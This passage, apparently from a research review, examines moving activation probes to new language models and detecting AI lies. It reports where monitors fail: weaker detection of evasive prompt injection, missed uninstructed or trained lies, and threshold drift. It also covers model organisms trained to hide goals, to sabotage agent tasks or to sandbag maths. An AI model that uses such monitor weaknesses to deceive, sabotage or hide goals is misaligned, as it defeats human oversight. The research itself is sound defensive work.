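| What the probe separates | New model's own probe (AUROC) | Carried probe (AUROC) | Above-chance AUROC kept |
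|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
| Unsafe prompts and safe ones that sound unsafe | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
| Hard and easy maths problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| True and false answers | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% |

On the 18 pairs that involve Llama or OLMo, the corresponding shares were 99.0%, 96.5%, 94.4% and 86.6%. The maths result is weaker evidence than its percentage suggests, because the new model's own probe wasn't very accurate and the test had only 108 problems. The truthfulness result also depended on the layer. When Alpman and Altun read activations halfway through the models instead of 60% of the way through, the share kept for truthfulness on the first 12 pairs fell to 59%, while the shares for the other three tasks stayed above 96%.

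A carried probe can still work quite well at a fixed false-positive rate. Alpman and Altun tested probes on XSTest, a dataset that tests for false alarms, and set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of safe prompts. The carried mean-difference probe caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts, and the new model's own probe caught 86.0%. But they had to set the thresholds using safe prompts from XSTest itself. When they used ordinary harmless prompts from elsewhere, the carried probe flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts and the new model's own probe flagged 27%, so most of these false alarms don't come from moving the probe.

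Deliberate evasion widened the gap between carried and native probes. After attackers had 20 attempts to adjust a prompt-injection attack, a carried probe caught 50% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 83% for a native probe. (Prompt injection hides instructions in the text a model processes.)

Fitting a probe directly on the new model with a few labelled examples would often work as well as carrying over the old one. Matching the carried probe took at most 4 labelled examples on XSTest, about 19 on harmful requests, 21 on truthfulness and 57 on maths problems. If the labels depend only on the prompts and the developer still has the old labelled texts, fitting a new probe takes little effort and usually works better, as Alpman and Altun themselves say. Carrying over the old probe makes sense mainly when the texts are gone, private, or held by another company.

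The choice of anchors also affects how well a probe transfers. Alpman and Altun transferred a prompt-injection probe to another model and tested it on a dataset with different phrasing. Replacing the SQuAD anchor sentences with an equal mix of prose, code, dialogue and non-English text raised the probe's AUROC from 0.781 to 0.887. Using 5,000 SQuAD sentences instead of 600 raised it only to 0.849. Averaging probes transferred from several model families closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap on three of the four main tasks.

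A developer who replaces a model repeatedly might move the same probe more than once. Two successive moves typically kept at least 95.7% of what a direct move kept, but in the worst case they kept only 47.1%.

### Why mean-difference probes move well

Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the two classes' average activations. A mean-difference probe simply uses $w = \Delta\mu$. More elaborate probes also take account of how much activations vary within each class. The textbook form is

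$$w = \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within the classes. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ puts more weight on directions in which activations barely vary, because even a small difference between the classes stands out there. Logistic regression makes a similar adjustment implicitly. This often improves a probe on its own model, but low-variance directions line up poorly between models. They are also hard to estimate. When Alpman and Altun fitted a strongly adjusted probe on two separate halves of the training data, the two versions had a cosine below 0.2. For mean-difference probes, the cosine was between 0.78 and 0.97.

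To measure how much the adjustment hurts a carried probe, they blended $\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity matrix, moving gradually from an almost fully adjusted probe to the mean difference. As the probe approached the mean difference, its AUROC after being carried over rose from 0.866 to 0.970 on XSTest and from 0.602 to 0.824 on truthfulness, on the first 12 pairs. Extra training data could also make a carried probe worse, because the probe learned details specific to the original model. With a mostly adjusted truthfulness probe, going from 30 to 300 labelled texts raised AUROC on the original model from 0.826 to 0.889 but lowered it on new models from 0.719 to 0.625.

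A probe can keep the largest share of its accuracy after a move and still be less accurate than another probe. Sadeghi and Becker's best adjusted probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on their own models, so the shares they kept imply roughly 0.87 to 0.94 after a move. Mean-difference probes had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.89 before any move. Sadeghi and Becker used more than 20 times as many anchors as Alpman and Altun's basic setup, which may partly explain why their adjusted probes still worked after the move. Alpman and Altun also found an exception in their own data, the prompt-injection test with different phrasing, where logistic probes did better than mean-difference probes (0.835 against 0.781).

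### Why a map that fits better can transfer worse

Alpman and Altun found that maps that better predicted one model's activations from the other's were worse at transferring probes. With 20,000 anchors, a ridge map explained 66% of the variance in held-out anchors, compared with 41% for a rotation with one overall scaling factor. Yet mean-difference probes averaged an AUROC of 0.870 across the four tasks with the ridge map and 0.891 with the rotation. Neural networks also fit better but transferred probes worse.

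Suppose two models each have two coordinates that already line up. In each coordinate, the models share a signal, and each adds its own independent noise with a variance of 1. The shared signal has a variance of 9 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. The best linear prediction of one model's activations from the other's multiplies the first coordinate by $9/(9+1) = 0.9$ and the second by $0.25/(0.25+1) = 0.2$. The total squared error is 4 if the coordinates are left alone and 3.1 with this scaling.

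But the map also changes a probe of (0.6, 0.8) into (0.54, 0.16), which points 37° away from the original. If harmful and harmless texts are three standard deviations apart along the original direction, with equal spread in every direction, AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.955. The map shrinks the second coordinate because neutral text varies little along it, even though the probe depends heavily on that coordinate.

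Alpman and Altun measured this kind of distortion in the real maps. The quarter of directions where SQuAD sentences varied most accounted for 97.3% of their variance. About 20% of the truthfulness probe's squared weight and 40% of the maths probe's lay outside those directions. The ridge map shrank the lowest-variance quarter of directions about seven times as much as the highest-variance quarter. A rotation can't do this because it scales all the directions it covers equally.

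*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found a similar pattern when matching sentences between models trained separately on different languages. A general linear map with an offset had a lower squared error than a rotation (0.439 against 0.689), but the rotation found the correct match more often.

### Describing a text by its angles to anchors

A developer can avoid fitting a map by using relative representations, which describe each text by its distance from every anchor. The description therefore has the same number of coordinates in every model. In the two-dimensional example, the new text is at 18° to the first anchor, 72° to the second and 172° to the third. These angles are the same in both models because a rotation doesn't change them.

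Bakker and Louizos join a model's activations from all its layers into one long vector $g(x)$, so they don't have to decide which layers correspond. For anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the $i$-th coordinate of the description is

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\,\lVert g(a_i) \rVert}\right)$$

They train a probe on these $k$ angles in the old model, freeze it, and apply it to the same $k$ angles in the new model. The new model has to process the anchors once, but the anchors need no labels. Using angles instead of raw activations reduced performance only slightly on the original model. On unsafe responses to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, for example, AUROC was 0.949 with angles and 0.965 with an ordinary probe.

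The tests covered trivia, safety and maths tasks. The trivia tasks used multiple-choice questions, and one probe predicted which option the model would choose while another predicted which was correct. In the safety tasks, the probe predicted whether Llama Guard would classify the model's response as unsafe. In the maths task, the probe used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. The trivia and safety tests used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the maths test used four with 4 to 12 billion.

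| What the probe predicts | Same model (AUROC) | New model (AUROC) | Above-chance AUROC kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99% |
| The correct option | 0.937 | 0.896 | 91% |
| Unsafe responses, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The paper's figure of at least 85% is an average for each kind of task, and the result on BeaverTails was lower. The results also depend on choosing a good source. For each new model, Bakker and Louizos picked the probe that worked best on the other labelled models in the pool. Without this selection, the average AUROC on BeaverTails was 0.811.

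The loss is larger at a fixed threshold. At a 10% false-positive rate, which is already high for a safety monitor, the share of unsafe BeaverTails responses caught fell from 82.0% on the same model to 63.5% on a new one. On Toxic-chat, the share caught fell from 65.9% to 53.0%.

Every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B performed near or below chance on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, although that model's own probe worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model on those questions, at 55.8%. Across all the trivia tests, probes for the correct option worked much better on models that answered more questions correctly. This is mildly encouraging for developers moving a probe to a stronger model, but it can warn them of a failure before deployment only if they have labelled questions to measure the new model's accuracy.

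### Two verdicts on relative representations

Alpman and Altun reimplemented Bakker and Louizos's method and got much worse results. They gave it the same 600 SQuAD anchors as their rotation and tested both on the same 30 pairs.

| Method | Type of probe | Median AUROC over four tasks | Unsafe XSTest prompts caught, with about 5% of safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Mean difference | 0.878 | 81.1% |
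| Rotation | Logistic | 0.820 | 50.7% |
| Relative representations | Mean difference | 0.706 | 40.6% |
| Relative representations | Logistic | 0.712 | 6.2% |

A broken implementation is unlikely to explain this, because the relative probes worked reasonably well on their original models. The most obvious difference between the two tests is the choice of anchors. Bakker and Louizos took their anchors from the same dataset as the probe's training examples, so a harmful request had other harmful requests among its anchors. Alpman and Altun used encyclopedia-style sentences, which may not help much to distinguish one request from another.

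The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Bakker and Louizos found that one of their weaker transfers between datasets involved texts further from the anchors, but drawing half the anchors from each dataset did not improve average AUROC. The two sets of results are also not directly comparable, because Bakker and Louizos choose the best source model while Alpman and Altun report the median over all pairs. Neither paper compares the methods directly using anchors that resemble the task. For a developer who has only neutral text, the rotation is clearly the better choice on current evidence. It also takes less compute, because it reads a single layer and adds one dot product.

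### When the label depends on the model

Most of Alpman and Altun's tasks use input labels, which stay the same whichever model reads the prompt. To test a behaviour label, they used sycophancy, counting a prompt as positive if the model changed its answer to match the user's stated opinion. When they moved probes between four of their models, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes and from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-difference probes.

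The models often disagreed about which prompts were positive. The labels for a pair of models differed on 21.7% of the 300 test prompts, and on 30.2% of the prompts where the user's opinion went against both models' own answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 on the full set and 0.26 on that subset.

Alpman and Altun separated the effect of changing the labels from the effect of moving the probe to the new model. They first scored the old model's activations against its own labels, then against the new model's labels, and finally applied the transferred probe to the new model's activations.

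| Prompts and probe | Old model, old labels | Old model, new labels | New model, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, mean difference | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 |
| All prompts, logistic | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 |
| Opinion against both models, mean difference | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 |
| Opinion against both models, logistic | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 |

In the third row, nearly all the loss comes from changing the labels. The carried probe does no better on the new model's activations than the old probe did on the old model's. This suggests that the carried probe detects the kind of prompt that made the old model give in, rather than whether the new model is about to give in. A better map wouldn't fix that. The other rows show that moving the probe can also add a substantial loss, especially for logistic probes. The test covers only 32 distinct claims, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

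Probes trained on other behaviour labels transferred well. Sadeghi and Becker asked models about obscure facts and labelled a question "unknown" for a model if none of its six answers was correct. The labels agreed only moderately between models (a kappa of 0.56 to 0.65), but probes moved to another model kept 89% to 96% of above-chance AUROC. Models declined to answer most of their "unknown" questions. Bakker and Louizos's most successful probe also predicted a behaviour, namely which option a model would choose.

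Their maths test shows that probes can transfer even when the two models' labels often disagree. Llama-3.1-8B solved about 43% of the problems and Qwen3-4B about 85%, so their labels must have differed on at least about two problems in five. Probes for correctness still kept 88% of their above-chance AUROC on average. A behaviour probe can still work on the new model if it has learned an internal signal that both models share, such as a sign that a solution is going wrong. If it has only learned which prompts the old model fails on, its accuracy depends on the new model failing on the same prompts. A developer can't tell which of these the probe has learned from the old model alone.

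### From smaller models to larger ones

Several of these tests moved a probe from a smaller model to a larger one, although size is only a rough guide to capability. The last column compares the moved probe with one fitted on the larger model.

| Source | From | To | Task | Carried probe and larger model's own (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and Louizos | Llama 1B | Llama 70B | Correct option on general-knowledge questions | 0.948 and 0.960 |
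| Alpman and Altun | Models of 4B to 9B | Gemma-4-12B | Unsafe prompts | 0.971 and 0.982 |
| Alpman and Altun | Models of 4B to 9B | Gemma-4-12B | True and false answers | 0.841 and 0.907 |
| Bakker and Louizos | Models of 3B to 8B | Gemma-3-12B | Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat | 0.726 and 0.869 |
| Bakker and Louizos | Models of 3B to 8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat | 0.669 and 0.731 |
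| Bakker and Louizos | Models of 4B to 12B | GPT-OSS-20B | Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.524 and about 0.79 |

The Llama result is the clearest case of a weak model's probe working on a much stronger one. The 1B model's probe for the correct option reached only 0.682 on the 1B model and worked far better on the 70B model. The 70B model's probe was at chance on the 1B model (0.505). Bakker and Louizos suggest that the small model's probe uses features that remain useful in larger models, while the large model's probe depends on distinctions that the small one lacks or represents differently. But the models belong to one family, and the correct answer to a question is an input label that a stronger model should represent more clearly.

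The results on unsafe responses are less reassuring. Bakker and Louizos's probes transferred well to OLMo-3-7B on Toxic-chat (0.876), but worse to the two larger models. Those models also come from different families, so size may not be the cause. GPT-OSS-20B differs in design too. It was the only mixture-of-experts model in the maths test, meaning that it sends each token through only some of its components. The estimates are also noisy, especially for Gemma-3-12B, whose Toxic-chat result has a standard error of 0.114.

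The maths failure is harder to dismiss as noise. A new probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's activations predicted correctness fairly well, but the transferred probe performed close to chance. Probes for the correct trivia option transferred to the same model with an average AUROC of 0.944, so a developer who tested the transfer only on trivia would have had no reason to expect the maths probe to fail.

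## Lie detectors trained on other models' text and tested on stronger models

A developer who still has the old labelled transcripts doesn't need to transfer a probe's weights to the new model. They can run the new model on the transcripts and train a new probe on its activations. This avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates, but the probe still has to recognise the new model's own lies after training on lies from other models, people or templates. Probes trained on text written largely by weaker models can work on much stronger ones, at least when a lie contradicts something in the conversation. The results are much more mixed for lies about goals that a model acquired in training.

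### Fitting a probe to old transcripts

Suppose each old transcript has a context $x_i$, a reply $y_i$ and a label $\ell_i$, which is 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest reply. The developer feeds the whole transcript, including the reply, through the new model. The model writes nothing. It processes the old reply as if it had written that reply itself, which produces activations $h_{\text{new}}(x_i, y_i)$. Logistic regression then finds the weights $w$ and constant $c$ that minimise

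$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-\ell_i\,(w \cdot h_{\text{new}}(x_i, y_i) + c)}\right)$$

In deployment, the probe monitors replies that the new model wrote. Refitting therefore accounts for the change in $P(h \mid x, y)$, the activations a given text produces, but not for the change in $P(y \mid x)$, the replies the model writes to a given prompt.

The old labels also have to be right for the new model, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) partly avoid this problem by training only on "contextual falsehoods", where the transcript itself contains clear evidence against the statement. For example, a tool might report that a test failed, and the assistant might then tell the user it passed. Any model competent enough to follow the conversation should know the statement is false, so the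 label carries over to a stronger model. They call other knowing falsehoods "introspective". If a model denies having a hidden goal, for instance, nobody can label the denial without knowing whether that model believes it has one.

### What the probe may learn instead of lying

A probe trained on old transcripts can learn anything that separates the lies from the honest replies, so there is a risk that it learns how a particular author writes. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They used DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 paired truthful and deceptive replies that Cundy and Gleave (2025) generated with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. In one example, an executive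 asks about a content-filtering failure recorded in the system prompt, and one reply admits it while the other denies it.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues also had the Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive replies to the same prompts. They trained linear probes on either these replies or the other models' replies, and tested each probe on both sets. A probe trained on the other models' replies was worse at telling lies from truthful replies when tested on Llama's own. At thresholds strict enough to catch nearly all the lies, it flagged more than half of the 8B model's truthful replies.

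The same kind of probe did best when both the training and test replies came from the other models. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, the false positive rate stayed below 3% for every Llama model larger than 1B. A developer who tests a probe on held-out text from the old collection may therefore see an excellent result and then get many false alarms on the new model's replies. At 70B, probes trained on the model's own replies and tested on the other models' replies produced nearly as many false alarms as probes trained and tested the other way round.

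Changing the subject matter has a similar effect. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues trained probes on MASK, a dataset that puts models under pressure to lie, and applied them to DolusChat. The probes for Qwen3 models flagged more than 30% of truthful replies while catching 90% of lies. The probes for Llama models did better, but they still flagged more truthful replies than probes trained on DolusChat.

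Researchers often collect lies by telling a model to lie, so a probe may also learn the shortcut of detecting that instruction instead of the lie. Suppose a probe reads two independent internal signals, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first rises by 2 when a reply contradicts information stored in the model, and the second rises by 3 when someone has told the model to lie. If every lie in the training data was instructed, the best linear probe weights the signals in the ratio 2 to 3.

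| Probe | Instructed lies: AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Uninstructed lies: AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both signals | 0.99 | 90% | 0.78 | 11% |
| Uses only the first signal | 0.92 | 37% | 0.92 | 37% |

The probe that performs much better on the training data is much worse at catching lies the model was not asked to tell, because it puts most of its weight on a signal that no longer changes when the model tells such lies.

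*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* provides some evidence that real probes give the most weight to the wrong directions in a model's activations. In a deception probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most heavily weighted directions seemed to encode surface features of the training set. The probe transferred better when it was restricted to a few of the main directions in which the training activations vary. On a task about insider trading, having a language model choose those directions by reading example texts closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on the test data. On a task about deliberate underperformance, it closed only 25%. The useful signal was present in both cases, but ordinary training had not isolated it. Cundy and Gleave also found that their own detector relied somewhat on the syntax of a reply.

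### The FIBS dataset

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tried to make these shortcuts less useful by building a much larger and more varied dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). It has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including trivia, medical questions, social deception games, tool use and long documents. Half of the transcripts end in a knowing falsehood.

About three-quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. The first answer and the follow-up answer can each be honest or deceptive, giving four combinations. For example, an assistant that gave the wrong capital city might then admit the mistake or insist that it was right. The label depends only on the last answer, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting an earlier falsehood. In 39,250 transcripts, the last answer is fixed text that appears under both labels, such as "Yes, I was being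 straight with you", which is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one.

They also balanced the two labels by the length of the last answer and the number of messages. They kept a transcript only if four language models all agreed with its label. They estimated an error rate of 0.74% by checking a sample with Claude Fable 5. This rate measures disagreement with another model, so it would miss any mistakes that all the judges share.

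FIBS is entirely off-policy for almost every model in the experiments. Gemma-3-27B and a version of it with refusals removed wrote 47% of the final answers, and another 25% are templates or copied text. The only probed models that contributed anything are Qwen3.5-122B, which wrote 3%, and Nemotron-3 Super, which wrote 0.7%.

One shortcut probably remains, because text written under a hidden instruction is more common among the falsehoods than among the honest answers. The model that wrote the generated follow-up answers received such an instruction for all of them except honest answers that followed an honest first answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues then removed the instructions from the stored transcripts. Honest corrections also needed an instruction, which makes this clue less reliable but doesn't eliminate it.

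### Four probes and a difference between two answers

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe, each of which reads six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. The parameter counts are for Qwen3.5-397B.

| Probe | What it reads | How it works | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | The last token of the answer | A linear probe at each layer, with the scores averaged | 24,582 |
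| MLPEnsemble | The last token of the answer | A small neural network at each layer, with the scores averaged | 6.3 million |
| EFC | Every token of the last question and answer | Combines the layers, then uses the mean and covariance over tokens | 3.2 million |
| Axial | Every token of the last question and answer | A small transformer that compares tokens, then layers | 7.3 million |

To check a transcript $T$, they usually append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and supply the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The final score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two versions. Suppose the probe's score has one part $c(T)$ that depends on the transcript's style or topic and another part $d(T, a)$ that depends on whether answer $a$ is true. If "Yes" would be the lie, then

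$$s(T, \text{Yes}) - s(T, \text{No}) = d(T, \text{Yes}) - d(T, \text{No})$$

and $c(T)$ cancels out. Real scores won't divide this neatly, but the method should reduce the kind of false alarm that Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues found with foreign text. It also means that the probe reads the same few words every time, whoever wrote the rest of the transcript. That may be one reason why probes trained on FIBS moved to models' own text so much better than those trained on DolusChat, although nobody has isolated its effect from those of the larger dataset and the more complex probes.

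### Catching sabotage by larger agents

In the main tests, a user gave an agent an ordinary task, and in some runs the system prompt added a hidden harmful one, such as sending money to a stranger's account. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for sabotage by agents, and 628 tasks from BashArena, which involves system administration. After each step they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested. A language model marked the step where the hidden task began, and the probe had to distinguish that step and later ones from earlier steps and honest runs.

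The agents wrote these transcripts themselves, so they test whether probes trained on other models' text also work on a model's own. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors that read only the agents' actions. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a much larger model.

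The probe had an advantage in this comparison. The text monitors did not receive the agent's system prompt, but the agent's activations could carry information about the hidden instruction in it. Detecting the instruction alone would not explain the result, because the steps before the sabotage began have the same system prompt and count as harmless. On Qwen3.5-397B, the harmless steps included 11,021 from honest runs and 5,875 from before the sabotage. A probe that detected only the instruction would score sabotage steps above all the honest-run steps but the same as the pre-sabotage steps, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The probes did much better than that, so they must have picked up something about the actions. A model that turned to sabotage without instructions would not give the probe this advantage.

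In one comparison at a 1% false-positive rate, a text monitor built on GPT-6.1 Sol also caught more sabotage steps in Kimi K3's transcripts than any probe did, when Hollinsworth and colleagues counted the monitor's refusals and blocked requests as alarms.

They set every threshold using harmless steps from the same test, so the 1% rate does not show how many false alarms a threshold chosen beforehand would cause. A rate of 1% per step is also not especially low for an agent, because an honest SHADE-Arena run by Qwen3.5-397B has about 31 steps. If false alarms were independent, 27% of honest runs would trigger at least one. False alarms are probably clustered, which would make the true share lower.

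The wording of the question also affects detection. For BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked about "a hidden side task", which describes the test almost exactly. This wording raised AUROC over the more general question by 0.03 to 0.07 on Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3 Ultra and by up to 0.12 on Kimi K3. A developer would not normally know what kind of sabotage to ask about.

### More text and larger models

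Training on more of FIBS kept improving detection up to the full training set of 152,980 transcripts, though most of the later gains were small. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised AUROC on SHADE-Arena by 0.003 to 0.010 on Qwen3.5-397B and by at most 0.005 on Nemotron-3 Ultra. On Kimi K3, the gain was 0.026 for the axial probe and 0.175 for the MLPEnsemble probe. The 0.175 gain may partly reflect the training settings, which were chosen on Qwen and suited the MLPEnsemble probe less well on Kimi K3.

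Variety mattered less than the dataset's emphasis on it would suggest. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 sources instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by no more than 0.005. More sources helped most with 6,000 transcripts, and mainly compared with a single source. These figures are averages for Qwen3.5-397B on one benchmark. A developer who doesn't know what the next model's lies will look like might still want the variety.

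The same text also produced better probes on larger models. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested nine models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. On the larger ones, most AUROCs were above 0.90.

Small models' limited abilities explain part of this trend. Qwen3.5-2B started the hidden task in 66 of 206 runs and completed it in 12 of the 202 that could be graded. Qwen3.5-397B started it in 349 of 350 runs. A model that barely understands its task may have no clear internal record of having sabotaged it.

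On Kimi K3, the largest model, the simplest probe (LinearEnsemble) scored 0.89, compared with 0.94 for MLPEnsemble and 0.98 for both the axial and EFC probes. This is a single model from a different family, so the result doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests that developers should not assume a linear probe will be enough just because it worked on the predecessor.

### Prompted lies become easier to detect

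In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) measured lie detection across a wider range of 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They asked trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then used system prompts to make it answer honestly or lie. These system prompts included direct instructions, roleplay and various kinds of pressure.

They compared four detectors:

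- The Apollo probe, based on earlier work at Apollo Research, learns from true and false statements that the model reads under honest or deceptive system prompts.
- The Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe learns from the model's own answers about which country a city is in. It reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has just lied.
- The Unrelated Questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie, and looks for a pattern in how likely the model is to answer "yes".
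- A language-model judge reads the transcript, including the chain of thought.

All four detectors worked better on more capable models. Each detector's balanced accuracy correlated with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite measure of capability, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing scores 0.5.

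Cooney and colleagues trained the probes and the Unrelated Questions classifier separately for each model, so the trend doesn't show that an old detector keeps working on a stronger model. It shows that prompted lies become easier to detect in stronger models when the detector is trained on the same model. The Apollo probe provides slightly more direct evidence about training on text the model didn't write, because it used the same statements for every model. This off-policy text didn't obviously hurt detection of these lies, since the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for the DYL probe, which was trained on each model's own answers.

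There were large exceptions to the trend. Kimi K2.6 had the highest capability score, 54, but the Apollo probe reached only 0.84 on it and the DYL probe 0.73. The same probes reached 0.89 and 0.82 on Qwen3.5-4B, which had a capability score of 27. On Gemma-4-31B, the Apollo probe reached 0.95 and the DYL probe 0.68, so a developer's impression of how easy a model's lies are to detect could depend heavily on which probe they used.

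The index also gives a rough idea of the capability gap in the FIBS experiments. Gemma-3-27B, whose two versions wrote nearly half of that dataset's final answers, scores 10. Qwen3.5-122B, one of the models Hollinsworth and colleagues probed, scores 42.

### Models trained to hide a goal

Developers worry most about lies that a model learned in training and has a reason to conceal. Detectors did poorly in earlier tests on such lies. According to Cooney and colleagues, the 2025 benchmark Liars' Bench found that detectors of the Apollo and Unrelated Questions kind had balanced accuracy near chance in many settings. Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that Apollo-style probes worked poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A result on one model can't show whether greater capability caused the poor performance.

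Cooney and colleagues also question whether all the "lies" in earlier tests were lies. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence by reflex without representing it as false. They surveyed seven families of model organisms (models deliberately trained to behave badly) and found limited evidence that these held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. In one part of Liars' Bench, which pressures models not to reveal hazardous knowledge, an automated check disagreed with 34% of the labels on Llama-3.3-70B's supposed lies, so a detector can't score well against those labels.

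They therefore trained 13 new model organisms on Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, covering seven hidden behaviours. In one, the model assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. In another, it deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. To make each organism, they described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses without the system prompt.

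The model organisms' hidden beliefs appear in their chain of thought, and some organisms also apply them to unfamiliar tasks. Those trained to hold a belief about the user's gender were tested on new questions where gender mattered, such as translations into languages with gendered grammar. They acted on the belief in 60% of cases on Qwen3.5-27B and 78% on Qwen3.6-27B. This is stronger evidence of belief than earlier organisms provided, but it is far from proof.

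All three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities became much less accurate. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo and DYL probes rank trained lies equally well, but only the DYL probe does clearly better than chance at its threshold. Cooney and colleagues set both thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary replies from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Much of the Apollo probe's apparent collapse therefore comes from a threshold that no longer fits. The code released with the original work on that probe had a mistake in how it set the threshold. When Cooney and colleagues corrected it, the share of lies the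 probe caught in one test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The language-model judge still reached 0.82 on trained lies. But it had an advantage because it reads the chain of thought, and Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the chain of thought showed the hidden belief.

In a control experiment that helps explain the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave the ordinary Qwen3.5-27B the gender organism's instructions in a system prompt. The Apollo probe and the Unrelated Questions classifier still did badly, with AUROCs of at most 0.70, so they seem not to detect this kind of lie. The DYL probe reached 0.90 to 0.93. Its poorer results on the trained version suggest that fine-tuning changed how the model represents the lie, or whether it represents it as a lie.

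### Why two papers disagree about the same models

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their FIBS probes on seven of these organisms, all based on Qwen3.6-27B, and on an eighth that they built. They fitted new probes to each organism's activations. They compared each organism's denials of the goal it had with its denials of goals it didn't have, removing the chain of thought from both before applying the probe.

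The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 and caught a median of 40% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. The abstract's figure of up to 0.997 is for the organism built for the paper. Asking the model whether it had been truthful, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and 39% of lies caught. On the two gender organisms, the model's own answer was considerably better than the probe. So on hidden goals, the large dataset and the complex probe have not yet shown a clear advantage over asking the model directly.

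The results are still much better than those of Cooney and colleagues. For a closer comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues also scored lies against honest answers to control questions, as the earlier experiment had. This time they left the chain of thought in place.

| Detector | Training text | Four AuditBench-style behaviours | Gender | Maths underperformance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
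| DYL probe | The organism's own answers about cities | about 0.74 | about 0.83 | about 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Single-layer linear probes | FIBS | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Axial probe | FIBS | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The ranges in the second row cover four layers. Part of the gap between 0.75 and 0.94 comes from the design of the probe, because linear probes trained on the same text did worse than the axial probe at all four. How much FIBS contributes is harder to judge. At the worst layer, a linear probe trained on it did no better than DYL. At the best layer it gained about 0.11, but Hollinsworth and colleagues identified that layer using the test results.

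Even that gain might not come from the training text. The DYL figures average over organisms built on two Qwen versions, while the other figures cover only the newer one, and the questions differ. The probes also read different text. DYL reads the answer to a later question about lying, whereas the axial probe reads the whole denial. That denial includes a chain of thought in which the organism mentions its hidden goal, which could help a probe considerably. The comparison gives good reason to use probes that read more than one layer and token, but it doesn't show that training on other models' lies works better than training on a model's own.

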